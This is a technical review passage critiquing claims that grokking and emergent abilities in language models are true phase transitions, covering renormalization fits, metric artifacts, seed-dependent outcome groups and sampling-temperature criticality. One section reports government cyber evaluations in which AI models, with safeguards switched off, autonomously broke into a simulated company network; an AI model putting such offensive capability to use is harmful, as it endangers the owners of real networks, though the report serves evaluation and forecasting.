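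The agreement between five pairs of exponents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the blocking calculation supplies only two independent numbers, and they are nearly equal in size. If both growth factors had a size of 1.59, the relations would give 0.51 for α and γ, 0.49 for β, 1.49 for ν and 2.05 for δ, all within 11% of the direct values. A single number therefore matches the direct values about as well as the full calculation does. β is near one half because y and w are both near two thirds, which has nothing to do with Landau's square root.

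The minus sign in the second factor is hard to interpret physically. Taken literally, each blocking step would turn a network slightly past the transition into one slightly before it. Chen and colleagues attribute the sign to keeping only two couplings and avoid it by considering two steps at a time.

It isn't clear how precisely the data determine these factors. The fit gives the configuration at the centre a weight of 1, each neighbour in epoch 0.21 and each neighbour in weight decay 0.05. The centre and its two neighbours in epoch supply about 90% of the total weight across all 65 configurations, and each of the two fitted equations has three unknowns. The measured couplings also lie mostly along the field direction, so they vary too little along the temperature direction to give much information about growth there. Chen and colleagues give the five exponents without error bars. They also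 don't show that blocking leaves the couplings at the centre unchanged, as it must at a fixed point, where critical exponents are defined.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that the calculation places the neurons on a line. The average coupling between the closest 2.5% of pairs is only 2.1 times that between the most distant 2.5%, so each neuron interacts with all the others at broadly similar strength, like a unit in the Curie-Weiss magnet. If nearest and second neighbours are about as strongly coupled as the rest of the closest group, the two couplings that the calculation keeps account for less than 2% of a neuron's total interaction. Yet the formulas set d = 1, and Chen and colleagues state in their appendix that the relation between ν and dimension assumes short-range interactions. Even with short-range interactions, a chain of Ising spins has no transition above zero temperature.

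Even the 2.1-fold decline is weak evidence of a real geometry, because the ordering method is designed to put strongly coupled neurons side by side. Chen and colleagues compared it with a random order of the same neurons, where the average coupling is bound to be flat. A stricter control would scramble the couplings and then apply the same ordering method.

The most useful result in the paper is the direct measurement of ν, which doesn't depend on the line of neurons. In 350 runs across seven values of p, the epoch at which a run first reached 50% accuracy varied less, relative to its average, as p grew. This relative spread shrank roughly as p^(−0.71), and rescaling the accuracy curves accordingly made them overlap. This confirms that learning becomes more sharply timed in larger tasks, but it doesn't require a critical point. Averaging over p independent contributions would shrink the spread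 as p^(−0.5), averaging over p² would shrink it as 1/p, and the measured power lies between the two. Using the measurement to check the blocking calculation also assumes that p and the length of the line are equivalent measures of size, although the line has 500 neurons at every p.

*Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) assigns grokking to a different universality class, "mean-field / Ising-1D", on even thinner evidence. It identifies grokking with a tanh-shaped step, the exact solution for a boundary between two ordered phases in a field theory with Landau's m² and m⁴ terms. Many smooth processes have that shape, and mean-field and one-dimensional Ising models belong to different universality classes.

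### Avalanches and weight decay

Ping Wang has looked for criticality in gradients, the lists of adjustments that training makes to each parameter. The method sets a threshold that only the largest tenth of the entries in a gradient exceed. Each of those entries passes part of its value to its neighbours on an artificial graph, and the process repeats until no entry is above the threshold. The size of the avalanche is the number of times an entry passes on part of its value. If the largest avalanche grows as N^D for networks with N parameters, Wang calls D the cascade dimension.

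In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as networks of eight sizes learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks trained on all four possible inputs, so there were no unseen examples and this wasn't grokking in the usual sense. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) used modular addition with a separate test set, and D fell from 1.12 to 0.92.

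Wang interprets the two results as approaching the same critical state, D = 1, from opposite sides. But random gradients also give D ≈ 1. The method almost guarantees this because a tenth of all parameters always start above the threshold, so avalanches grow roughly in proportion to N. The experiments do show that gradient statistics change when a network generalizes. On modular addition, these statistics differed between successful and unsuccessful runs 100 to 200 epochs before accuracy rose, which could serve as a warning sign. Wang leaves the universality class open.

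In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) varied weight decay across 210 runs on addition modulo 97. The fitted probability of grokking reached one half at a weight decay of 0.0158 (95% interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Above this threshold, grokking time scaled as the distance from the threshold raised to the power −0.757. The interval for the exponent's magnitude, 0.725 to 0.799, excludes both 0.5 and the three-dimensional Ising value of 0.63, but it does not include uncertainty in the threshold.

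Those two reference values are exponents for a correlation length, whereas a waiting time has a separate exponent. For the mean-field magnet that exponent is 1, which the interval also excludes. Verma claims no universality class. To study the effect of size, Verma ran networks of 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters, each ten times at each of three weight decays, and describes these data as "instrumented but underpowered".

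In the same study, the threshold depended on details such as the type of network. With a limit of 10,000 epochs, it was about 0.051 for a plain multilayer network, 0.037 for an LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) and 0.014 for Mamba, a newer one. The small transformer's threshold fell to 0.0077 when Verma pooled four arithmetic operations under that limit.

### The size that these tests vary

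Bi and colleagues' dense grid remains the best evidence that grokking involves a transition. It supports the fairly narrow claim that, in one small transformer with one training recipe, the hidden layer reorganizes at a training fraction of about 0.4, and the change sharpens as the prime grows from 53 to 397. The claim could be tested at larger primes, where the crossing should stay near 0.42 and the susceptibility peak should keep growing. The test would be limited because the network's width stays at 128, which may eventually be too small for the task.

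This experiment kept the network the same size, whereas language-model developers make theirs larger. Even a complete set of exponents for modular addition would therefore not establish whether an ability appears more sharply in larger models.

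## How smooth improvement produces sharp scores

A score can rise steeply with model size even if nothing in the models changes abruptly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model must get all of them right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. A model with p = 0.90 succeeds about 0.5% of the time, and one with p = 0.99 succeeds about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the second model had an ability the first lacked.

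The same thing happens in a magnet whose units don't interact. If a field acts on 50 such units and h/T rises from 1.1 to 2.3, the magnetization rises only from 0.80 to 0.98, but the probability that all 50 units are +1 rises from 0.5% to 60%. There is no phase transition, because the units don't affect each other. A steep score curve therefore doesn't by itself indicate collective behaviour.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
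| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 0.9999 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

In the table, a task with ten times as many steps requires about a tenth of the error rate per step for the same score. To go from 10% to 90% success, the error rate has to fall by a factor of 21 or 22, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. If the error rate falls as a power of model size, a longer task therefore shifts the curve of score against the logarithm of model size towards larger models without making it steeper. At a true phase transition, the curve would get steeper as the system grew.

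### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that effects like this explain many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected. Their argument starts with the loss, which falls smoothly as model size increases. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss). The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is therefore about exp(−L × loss).

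Multiple-choice grading distorts progress differently. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Small test sets can also hide early progress. In the 50-step example, a model with a success rate of 0.80 per step would complete about one task in 70,000, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with 2,000 problems.

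Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed the score from exact accuracy to token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. The apparent jump became a smooth improvement. With more test problems, they measured above-chance accuracy in even the smallest model, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

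This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the curves had only four points. The two largest models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a jump anywhere in that 26-fold gap would have looked the same as gradual improvement. Partial credit for digits may also reward estimation rather than addition, since a model that can only estimate the size of a sum will often get the first digit right.

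The formula explains only part of the steepness. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If an answer has three independent digits, the error rate per digit fell from at least 54% to about 7%. That is at least a sevenfold drop for a thirteenfold increase in size, and the formula doesn't explain why it is so much faster than the fall in average loss on text over the same range.

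Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks use those metrics, since widely used metrics would account for most of the claims anyway. In a more direct test, they took tasks where the multiple-choice grade of Google's LaMDA models jumped, and found that the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

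They then deliberately produced "emergence" in image networks, where nobody had reported it. They trained autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, on small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to learn to reconstruct images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when success required classifying several characters in a row correctly.

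The image experiments show that a metric can create a sharp curve, but they don't show that this happened for any particular curve in the 2022 collection. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that nothing in their paper rules out emergent abilities in language models.

### When exact success matters

For many tasks, only complete success is useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the pass rate of generated code as an example of a score with no straightforward graded alternative. It also warns of hindsight bias, because researchers may identify the smooth metric only after seeing a jump in the metric people care about.

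The 50-step example shows how hard it can be to predict whole-task success from per-step success. If a forecaster expects a success rate per step of 0.99 and is off by 0.005 in either direction, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 47% to 78%. The assumption of independence matters even more. An average of 0.90 per step could mean that a model completes 90% of tasks perfectly and gets every step of the others wrong, in which case whole-task success is 90% instead of 0.5%. Recovery from mistakes also has a large effect. If a model fails 10% of steps on the first try but notices each failure and gets one independent second try, it fails only 1% of steps overall, which raises whole-task success from 0.5% to 60%.

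Forecasts can be poor even when the underlying quantity improves smoothly, and people affected by a sudden gain in usefulness will care little whether a phase transition caused it.

### Jumps under continuous metrics

Some jumps also remain after re-scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores against the loss models reached during training rather than their size. On the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy improved only once the loss fell below a certain value. The probability of the correct option and the Brier score also began to improve at a threshold.

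The Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results but not the ones on these exams. The different horizontal axis probably isn't the reason, since loss is a smooth function of model size and training, and a smooth change of axis can't create or remove a corner. But a corner may have a modest cause, such as the model learning the answer format. A model can know the answer to an exam question and still fail because it hasn't learned to reply with the letter of an option, and learning to do so could improve all three scores at once.

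According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, the choice of metric explains some reported cases of abrupt gains but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. Many of these changes happen during a single training run, as in grokking, so they are not evidence that an ability appears abruptly as models get larger.

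### Two groups of training runs

Most scaling curves use one training run at each model size. A run's result also depends on its random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group.

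As the networks grew, the most common accuracy across runs jumped from low to high. The share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The jump therefore came from a gradual change in how likely a run was to score above 20%.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead someone who trains only one network per size. Suppose failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 95%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 14% to 86%. But with one run per size, there is a 57% chance that the scores jump once from 5% to 95% and stay there. In most other cases, they go up and down.

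Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact scoring had created the two groups. They took the largest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over all answers. This measure changes continuously with the loss on each token, but the runs still formed two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't explain this split.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of existing models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 seeds for each mixture of the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

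| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy across seeds |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | near 0% for most |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| above 20% | about 25% or more for all |

With 10% MMLU questions, a model three times as large reached at least about 25% with every seed. The loss on the answers also formed separate groups, whereas the general training loss had a single smooth peak.

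Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the two groups differ mainly in whether a model answers in the required format. The experiment therefore demonstrates the statistical effect better than it demonstrates a gain in knowledge. The seeds also changed only the last part of the model, and the rest was already trained, so full training runs might vary more or less.

A separate experiment on English grammar suggests what the groups may be. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that each fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", but the wrong rule puts "Doesn't" first. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most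 scored 100% and some scored 0%. The networks that scored 0% had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

### How far the groups resemble competing states

Two groups of outcomes resemble the two states that compete at a first-order transition. In both cases a histogram has two peaks, and changing a control parameter changes the share of samples in each peak while the peaks stay far apart. The grammar experiment is the closest match, since both rules fit the training questions and a network can settle on either.

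In a magnet at equilibrium, the weights of the peaks depend on the free energies of the two states, and the magnet can in principle switch between them. A training run, however, usually ends in one state and stays there, so the share of successful runs depends on how many starting points lead to each state, as it would for the three-layer network with weight decay.

At an ordinary first-order transition, the range of the control parameter in which both states have a substantial share narrows as the system grows, until the average jumps. But in the addition experiment, network size is itself the control parameter, and no separate size makes the change in the odds sharper. A crossover in the probability of success should produce a gradual change over several sizes. Two peaks aren't enough to identify a first-order transition, since an Ising magnet just below its critical temperature also has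 two.

Zhao and colleagues did find an abrupt change at smaller sizes. The successful group first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and was already well separated from the failures. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The group's sudden appearance resembles that of a second valley in Landau's expansion with a cubic term. But layers and heads come in whole numbers, so the experiment can't show whether the group would have split off gradually if size could vary continuously.

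One could test for hysteresis by training a model with plenty of MMLU questions until it succeeds, then slowly reducing their share to 5%, where most new runs fail. If the model kept its ability long after the change, that would be better evidence of competing states than the histogram alone.

For forecasting, the minimum capacity needed for an ability may be more useful than the size at which most runs succeed. If a small model has a 10% chance of acquiring the ability, a single training run will usually miss it, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing it at least once.

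### Predicting a jump from smoother measurements

Forecasters need a quantity that changes before the score does, just as a magnet's susceptibility rises before its magnetization. Loss, success per step, or the success rate over many attempts might play a similar role for a language model.

The 2024 work on loss thresholds offered one such method. Models of different sizes that reach the same training loss tend to perform about equally on other tasks, as *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes in reviewing that work. A forecaster could therefore predict loss from compute and then the task score from loss. But no one knows where the threshold lies until someone trains a model past it. Another approach from 2024 is to fine-tune small models on the task itself. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Snell and others that this can make an ability appear at a smaller scale,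 which suggests that some small models had the capacity but had seen too few relevant examples.

Later researchers are less confident about general predictions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* describes emergence as a structural break, where the formula that fits small models doesn't apply to large ones. In that case, measuring the same score more precisely below the break won't help predict scores above it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still describes task performance as challenging to predict reliably.

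Post-training adds another source of error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) reports that it often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar pretraining compute can perform very differently. The paper's review of forecasting methods includes one that predicts loss from compute and then scores from loss, and another that groups tasks to isolate the predictable ones. The second is useful because it doesn't rely on one formula for every ability.

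### A steady index and a sudden cyber result

Results from late 2026 show how different a broad index and a single test can look. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, which work through a problem at length before answering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend.

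OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have similar scores on this index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists them as 162 and 166, a difference of about three and a half months on the trend. But on the hardest simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168.

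The network, called Zero Energy, had automated security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, the models had no internet access, and a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

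Small improvements in many independent steps could produce this contrast. Eleven successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, and twelve failures in a row are compatible with a rate as high as about 22%. If the attack took 50 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 97.0% to 99.5% would raise the overall rate from about 22% to about 78%. The 50 steps are only an illustration, since the models had to find their own route.

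Tests of separate skills fit this explanation fairly well. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reports that average success rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in network attack simulation, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%, but Zero Energy had no active defenders to evade.

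An earlier AISI test shows how partial credit can reveal progress that completion rates miss. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a weaker network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and no earlier model had completed it. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, still averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

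These results fit a simple model in which a run ends at its first failed step. The two averages correspond to success rates per step of about 95.3% and 97.6%, which predict full completion in 22% and 46% of runs. The observed counts were zero and three completions in ten runs each, and chance could explain the difference from those predictions. Some steps in real attacks are much harder than others, so the agreement doesn't establish that the steps were independent.

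A more abrupt change could also explain the Zero Energy results. According to Thesis9, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not observed in its earlier ranges. If the attack required this kind of research and Sol couldn't do it, one missing skill would account for all of Sol's failures. The index's steady rise is consistent with this, because an average over many benchmarks can rise smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly at different times.

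Neither explanation requires a collective transition. Comparing two commercial models can't test for one, because the models may differ in size, data and training methods, so there is no single control parameter, and because nobody has repeated the comparison at several system sizes. AISI plans to run the next version of its test separately for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from an existing foothold, which should help show which part of an attack a model can't complete.

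## Phase-transition models of language-model abilities

The finite-size test used for magnets does not work on a plot of a language model's score against its parameter count, because the parameter count is both the control parameter and the system size. If a score rises steeply at 100 billion parameters, researchers cannot redraw the same curve for a larger system to see whether the rise gets sharper.

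Adding units to a magnet doesn't take it across its phase transition. In the Curie-Weiss model, as the number of units grows, the average of |m| shrinks towards zero at T = 1.1 and settles near 0.525 at T = 0.9. Some other systems do cross a threshold as they grow. A Hopfield network can recall about 0.14 patterns per unit, so one that has to store 140 patterns fails with 500 units and succeeds with 2,000. An experimenter can increase both numbers while holding their ratio, the control parameter, fixed. With 14,000 patterns, the threshold moves from about 1,000 units to 100,000, and if the transition is real, the change from failure to success should take up a smaller fraction of the range. The equivalent test for a language model would need a task that can grow in a known way along with the model, but ordinary benchmarks have no adjustable size.

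Temperature is also a single number, unlike scale. *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that "scale" refers to a huge body of interdependent text, a network's interdependent and changing parameters, or both.

### Tokens as the units of a magnet

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, treat a language model as a magnet more literally than anyone did in the 2022 debate. In the O(N) model, each unit is an arrow with N components, and neighbouring arrows have lower energy when they align. With one component, an arrow can only point up or down, which gives the Ising model. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which serve as the components of an arrow, so a text of L tokens becomes a chain of L arrows. The arrows interact through attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on the others.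 Attention takes inner products between pairs of tokens and turns them into weights with the same exponential formula that gives the probabilities of a magnet's states.

In the O(N) model only neighbours interact, but attention can link any two tokens. Sun and Haghighat therefore keep only the links whose inner product is larger than is typical for two random vectors, and imagine the tokens in a space where linked tokens are neighbours. They call the dimension of that space, d, the internal dimension. They assume that the weaker links don't affect critical behaviour, which is risky because many weak links can matter more than a few strong ones. In the Curie-Weiss magnet, for example, the strength of each link is inversely proportional to the number of units, yet together these links produce the transition.

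Attention has a firmer connection to the Hopfield network. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) reviews a proof by Ramsauer and others that one update of a Hopfield network with continuous values is mathematically equivalent to attention. This means attention is a way of retrieving stored patterns, but it doesn't imply that anything special happens at a particular number of parameters.

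Sun and Haghighat define the energy of a text as

E = (1/L) Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢ·tⱼ

where tᵢ is the vector for token i and both sums run over the whole text. This double sum is the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, so it can't be negative. They nevertheless report energies of −4.0 and below, so the formula must at least lack a minus sign. With the sign corrected, a text that repeats one token 1,024 times has an energy 1,024 times lower than a text whose vectors point in unrelated directions. Low energy may therefore indicate repetition as much as meaning.

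### The change from sense to nonsense

The clearest result concerns sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and picks it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, they have 75% and 25% at T = 2.

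Sun and Haghighat used six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to continue Wikipedia text for 1,024 tokens at many temperatures. As the temperature rose towards 1.2, the energy rose to about −4.0 and the output changed from readable language to nonsense. This temperature and the maximum energy were the same for all six models, which surprised Sun and Haghighat.

This could happen without any collective effect, as a calculation for a single token shows. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to one sensible token at T = 1 and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100,000 unsuitable ones, so that each has a one-in-a-million chance. The combined probability of the unsuitable tokens rises to 28% at T = 1.1, 52% at T = 1.2 and 85% at T = 1.4. Energy and number of configurations compete as they do in a magnet, but within the choice of a single token. The Qwen2.5 models share a vocabulary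 and learned from similar text, so it would not be surprising if they all broke down at about the same temperature. Once a model had generated some nonsense, its next choice would be less certain, which would steepen the change.

In this part of the work, the control parameter, T, is separate from the system size, which is the length of the text. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, come closer to a finite-size test. They generated 1,000 texts at each temperature with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. To calculate susceptibility, they measured how much the sum of a text's token vectors varies between texts and divided that variation by text length. The susceptibility peaked near T = 1.4 in every model.

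They describe the peak as a divergence with an exponent γ of about 0.1. With an exponent this small, moving 100 times closer to the critical temperature raises the susceptibility by only 58%, so the divergence is hard to distinguish from a finite peak. They also report that the susceptibility converges as the texts lengthen from 100 to 300 tokens, which they treat as a sign of reliability. But at a true transition the peak should keep growing with length, so convergence at the peak would suggest a crossover.

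The curves for different models and prompts did not collapse onto one another. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the prompt and the parameter count each act like an external field. If so, the magnet analogy gives another reason to expect a crossover, since even a weak field along the order parameter removes the critical point. Their order parameter is the average token vector, and a prompt that steers every text towards the same topic will push that vector in one direction.

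Text generation isn't an equilibrium process either, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge. Each token follows the exponential formula, but a whole text does not, because the model chooses tokens one at a time and can't revise earlier ones. In equilibrium, the slope of energy against temperature equals the variance of the energy divided by T², so energy can never fall as temperature rises. But in Sun and Haghighat's own data, energy fell above T = 1.2 in the three smallest models.

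### Which fixed point?

From the temperature curves, Sun and Haghighat calculate the internal dimension. They fit a power law to the energy below T = 1.2, which gives the heat-capacity exponent α, and then combine two formulas:

dν = 2 − α and ν = 1/(d − 2)

Eliminating ν gives d = 2(2 − α)/(1 − α). The last column of the table gives the susceptibility exponent, γ = 2ν, which follows from the same theory.

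| Fitted α | Number of models | Internal dimension d | Implied ν | Implied γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.49 | 2 | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 0.56 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.58 | 1 | 6.8 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 7.3 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

All of these dimensions are above four, where an ordinary magnet has mean-field exponents and the relation dν = 2 − α fails. Sun and Haghighat take the formula ν = 1/(d − 2) from *Critical scaling in the large-N O(N) model in higher dimensions* (Mati, 2016), which derives it for a different, more exotic fixed point. At that fixed point, the free energy has a metastable local minimum but no lowest state. Mati concludes that physically sensible fixed points of this kind may exist between four and six dimensions, provided one accepts the metastability, and that the case of six or more dimensions needs further study. Four of the six language models have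 dimensions above six.

*On the UV completion of the O(N) model in 6−ε dimensions* (2020) describes these fixed points as metastable at best. Just above four dimensions, the fixed point has a negative coupling, which corresponds to a negative m⁴ term in Landau's expansion. In a real material, a negative m⁴ term usually causes a jump in m.

Temperature alone also can't bring a system to this fixed point. At an ordinary critical point with no field, only the distance from the critical temperature grows under repeated blocking, so an experimenter has one quantity to adjust. In Mati's solution, small departures from the fixed point grow at rates of d − 2, d − 4, d − 6 and so on. Two of these rates are positive between four and six dimensions, and three between six and eight. Each positive rate requires a separate adjustment. Eichhorn, Janssen and Scherer (2016), in *Critical O(N) models above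 four dimensions*, likewise find an additional growing direction in a related model with a cubic interaction. Sun and Haghighat vary only the temperature and don't explain why the other quantities would have the right values.

Their calculation of d can't fail, because any α below 1 corresponds to some dimension above two. Their only outside check is that the intrinsic dimension of the generated text, a geometric measure, is similar, at 5.2 to 6.2. Comparing a second exponent would be a stricter check. Ruan and colleagues' γ of 0.1 is well below the 0.38 to 0.51 in the table. It comes from a later generation of Qwen models, but exponents in a universality class should not depend on the model generation.

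### The claimed threshold at 7 billion parameters

Sun and Haghighat found that above T = 1.2, the energy fell again as the temperature rose in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but stayed high in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. They call this change with model size a "higher-depth" phase transition, meaning a transition in the type of transition, and place it at about 7 billion parameters. They conclude that large models are aware of producing nonsense and small ones are not, and count this awareness as an emergent ability.

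The formula for the energy contains no quantity that could measure awareness. It uses the vectors of the tokens in the text, but not the attention weights or the probabilities that the model assigned. At a very high temperature, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. If t is the vector by which a model looks up each token, the energy then depends only on the table of vectors and the length of the text, so one could calculate it without running the model. If each vector also has a component of just 10% of its length along one common direction, the energy of a random 1,024-token text is about 11 times as low as it would be without that component.

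The design of the models changes at the same model size as the energy. In the Qwen2.5 family, the three smaller models use one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them, while the models with 7 billion parameters or more use a separate table for each task. The two kinds of table are trained differently, and a difference in their shared component could by itself produce the reported threshold. Sun and Haghighat found the same threshold in versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics and programming, but those versions inherit the same table design. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with separate tables would show whether this design causes the threshold.

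Even without this complication, the data can't distinguish a jump from a steep rise, because they cover only six sizes from one family, three of up to 3 billion parameters and three of 7 billion or more. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the internal activity of models doing legal reasoning occupied 45% fewer dimensions at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. It compares this drop to symmetry breaking, and reports no such drop for mathematical reasoning. Internal activity is a better candidate for an order parameter than a benchmark score, but comparing two sizes doesn't show whether the change between them was abrupt or gradual.

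### Sigmoids that fall on one curve

*Phase-Transitional Scaling* treats some emergent abilities as phase transitions, with scores that follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with an adjustable threshold and sharpness. Across 12 abilities, the sigmoid fitted better in 47 of 48 comparisons. Data complexity accounted for 89% of the variation in the thresholds, and training dynamics for 76% of the variation in sharpness. After rescaling, curves from different architectures fell close to a single curve, which explained 94% of the variance. The sigmoid also predicted held-out results four times as accurately as a power law.

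We would expect a sigmoid from almost any score that starts near chance and ends near 100%. The order parameter of a large magnet instead stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises as the square root of the distance past it. The good fit also doesn't favour one mechanism, since *Phase-Transitional Scaling* links the curve to mean-field theory, to percolation and to noise carrying a network over a barrier. The first two usually give continuous transitions and the third is associated with first-order ones, so we can't determine the order of the transition from a curve compatible with all three.

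The collapse sounds more impressive, but a task made of independent steps produces it too. With k steps and a small error rate q per step, the chance of success is about exp(−kq). Suppose q falls as a power of the parameter count P, so that q = c/Pᵃ. Then

success = exp(−(P*/P)ᵃ), where P* = (kc)^(1/a)

The results for 50 steps and 5,000 steps collapse onto exactly the same curve when plotted against P/P*, even though this example has no interaction and no transition.

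In finite-size scaling, the collapse of curves onto one another is informative because the same threshold and exponents must fit every system size. If each curve gets its own threshold and sharpness, any set of sigmoids will coincide after rescaling. The decisive evidence would be sharpness that grows as a power of some system size, with an exponent predicted in advance. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* attributes sharpness to training dynamics rather than system size.

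Predicting better than a power law is useful, but a power law is a weak baseline because it has no ceiling and eventually predicts scores above 100%. The result's value to a forecaster also depends on which points the researchers held out. If they fit the sigmoid to models on both sides of the threshold, it only has to interpolate between them. Forecasting an ability that no model yet has is harder, because the low end of a sigmoid contains little information about where it will level off. Curves that level off at 50% and 100% can differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point when both are around 2%, and no affordable benchmark is precise enough to tell them apart.

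### A small transformer learns to spell

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Noah Hong and Tao Hong, examines the words a model produces during training instead of using benchmarks. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds, and sampled 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. They counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

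Several measurements changed at around the same time. The variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed, while the variety of correct words began to grow faster. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The training loss stayed smooth throughout, as it does when a Boltzmann machine passes through its transition.

Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the index of dispersion, which is the variance of a set of counts divided by their mean. They divided the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. Events that occur at random with no upper limit on their number follow a Poisson distribution and give an index of 1. During training, the index for correct words fell from about 1 to below 1, while the index for incorrect words rose towards 1. They interpret these changes as the model reorganizing from scattered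 successes to regular, structured usage.

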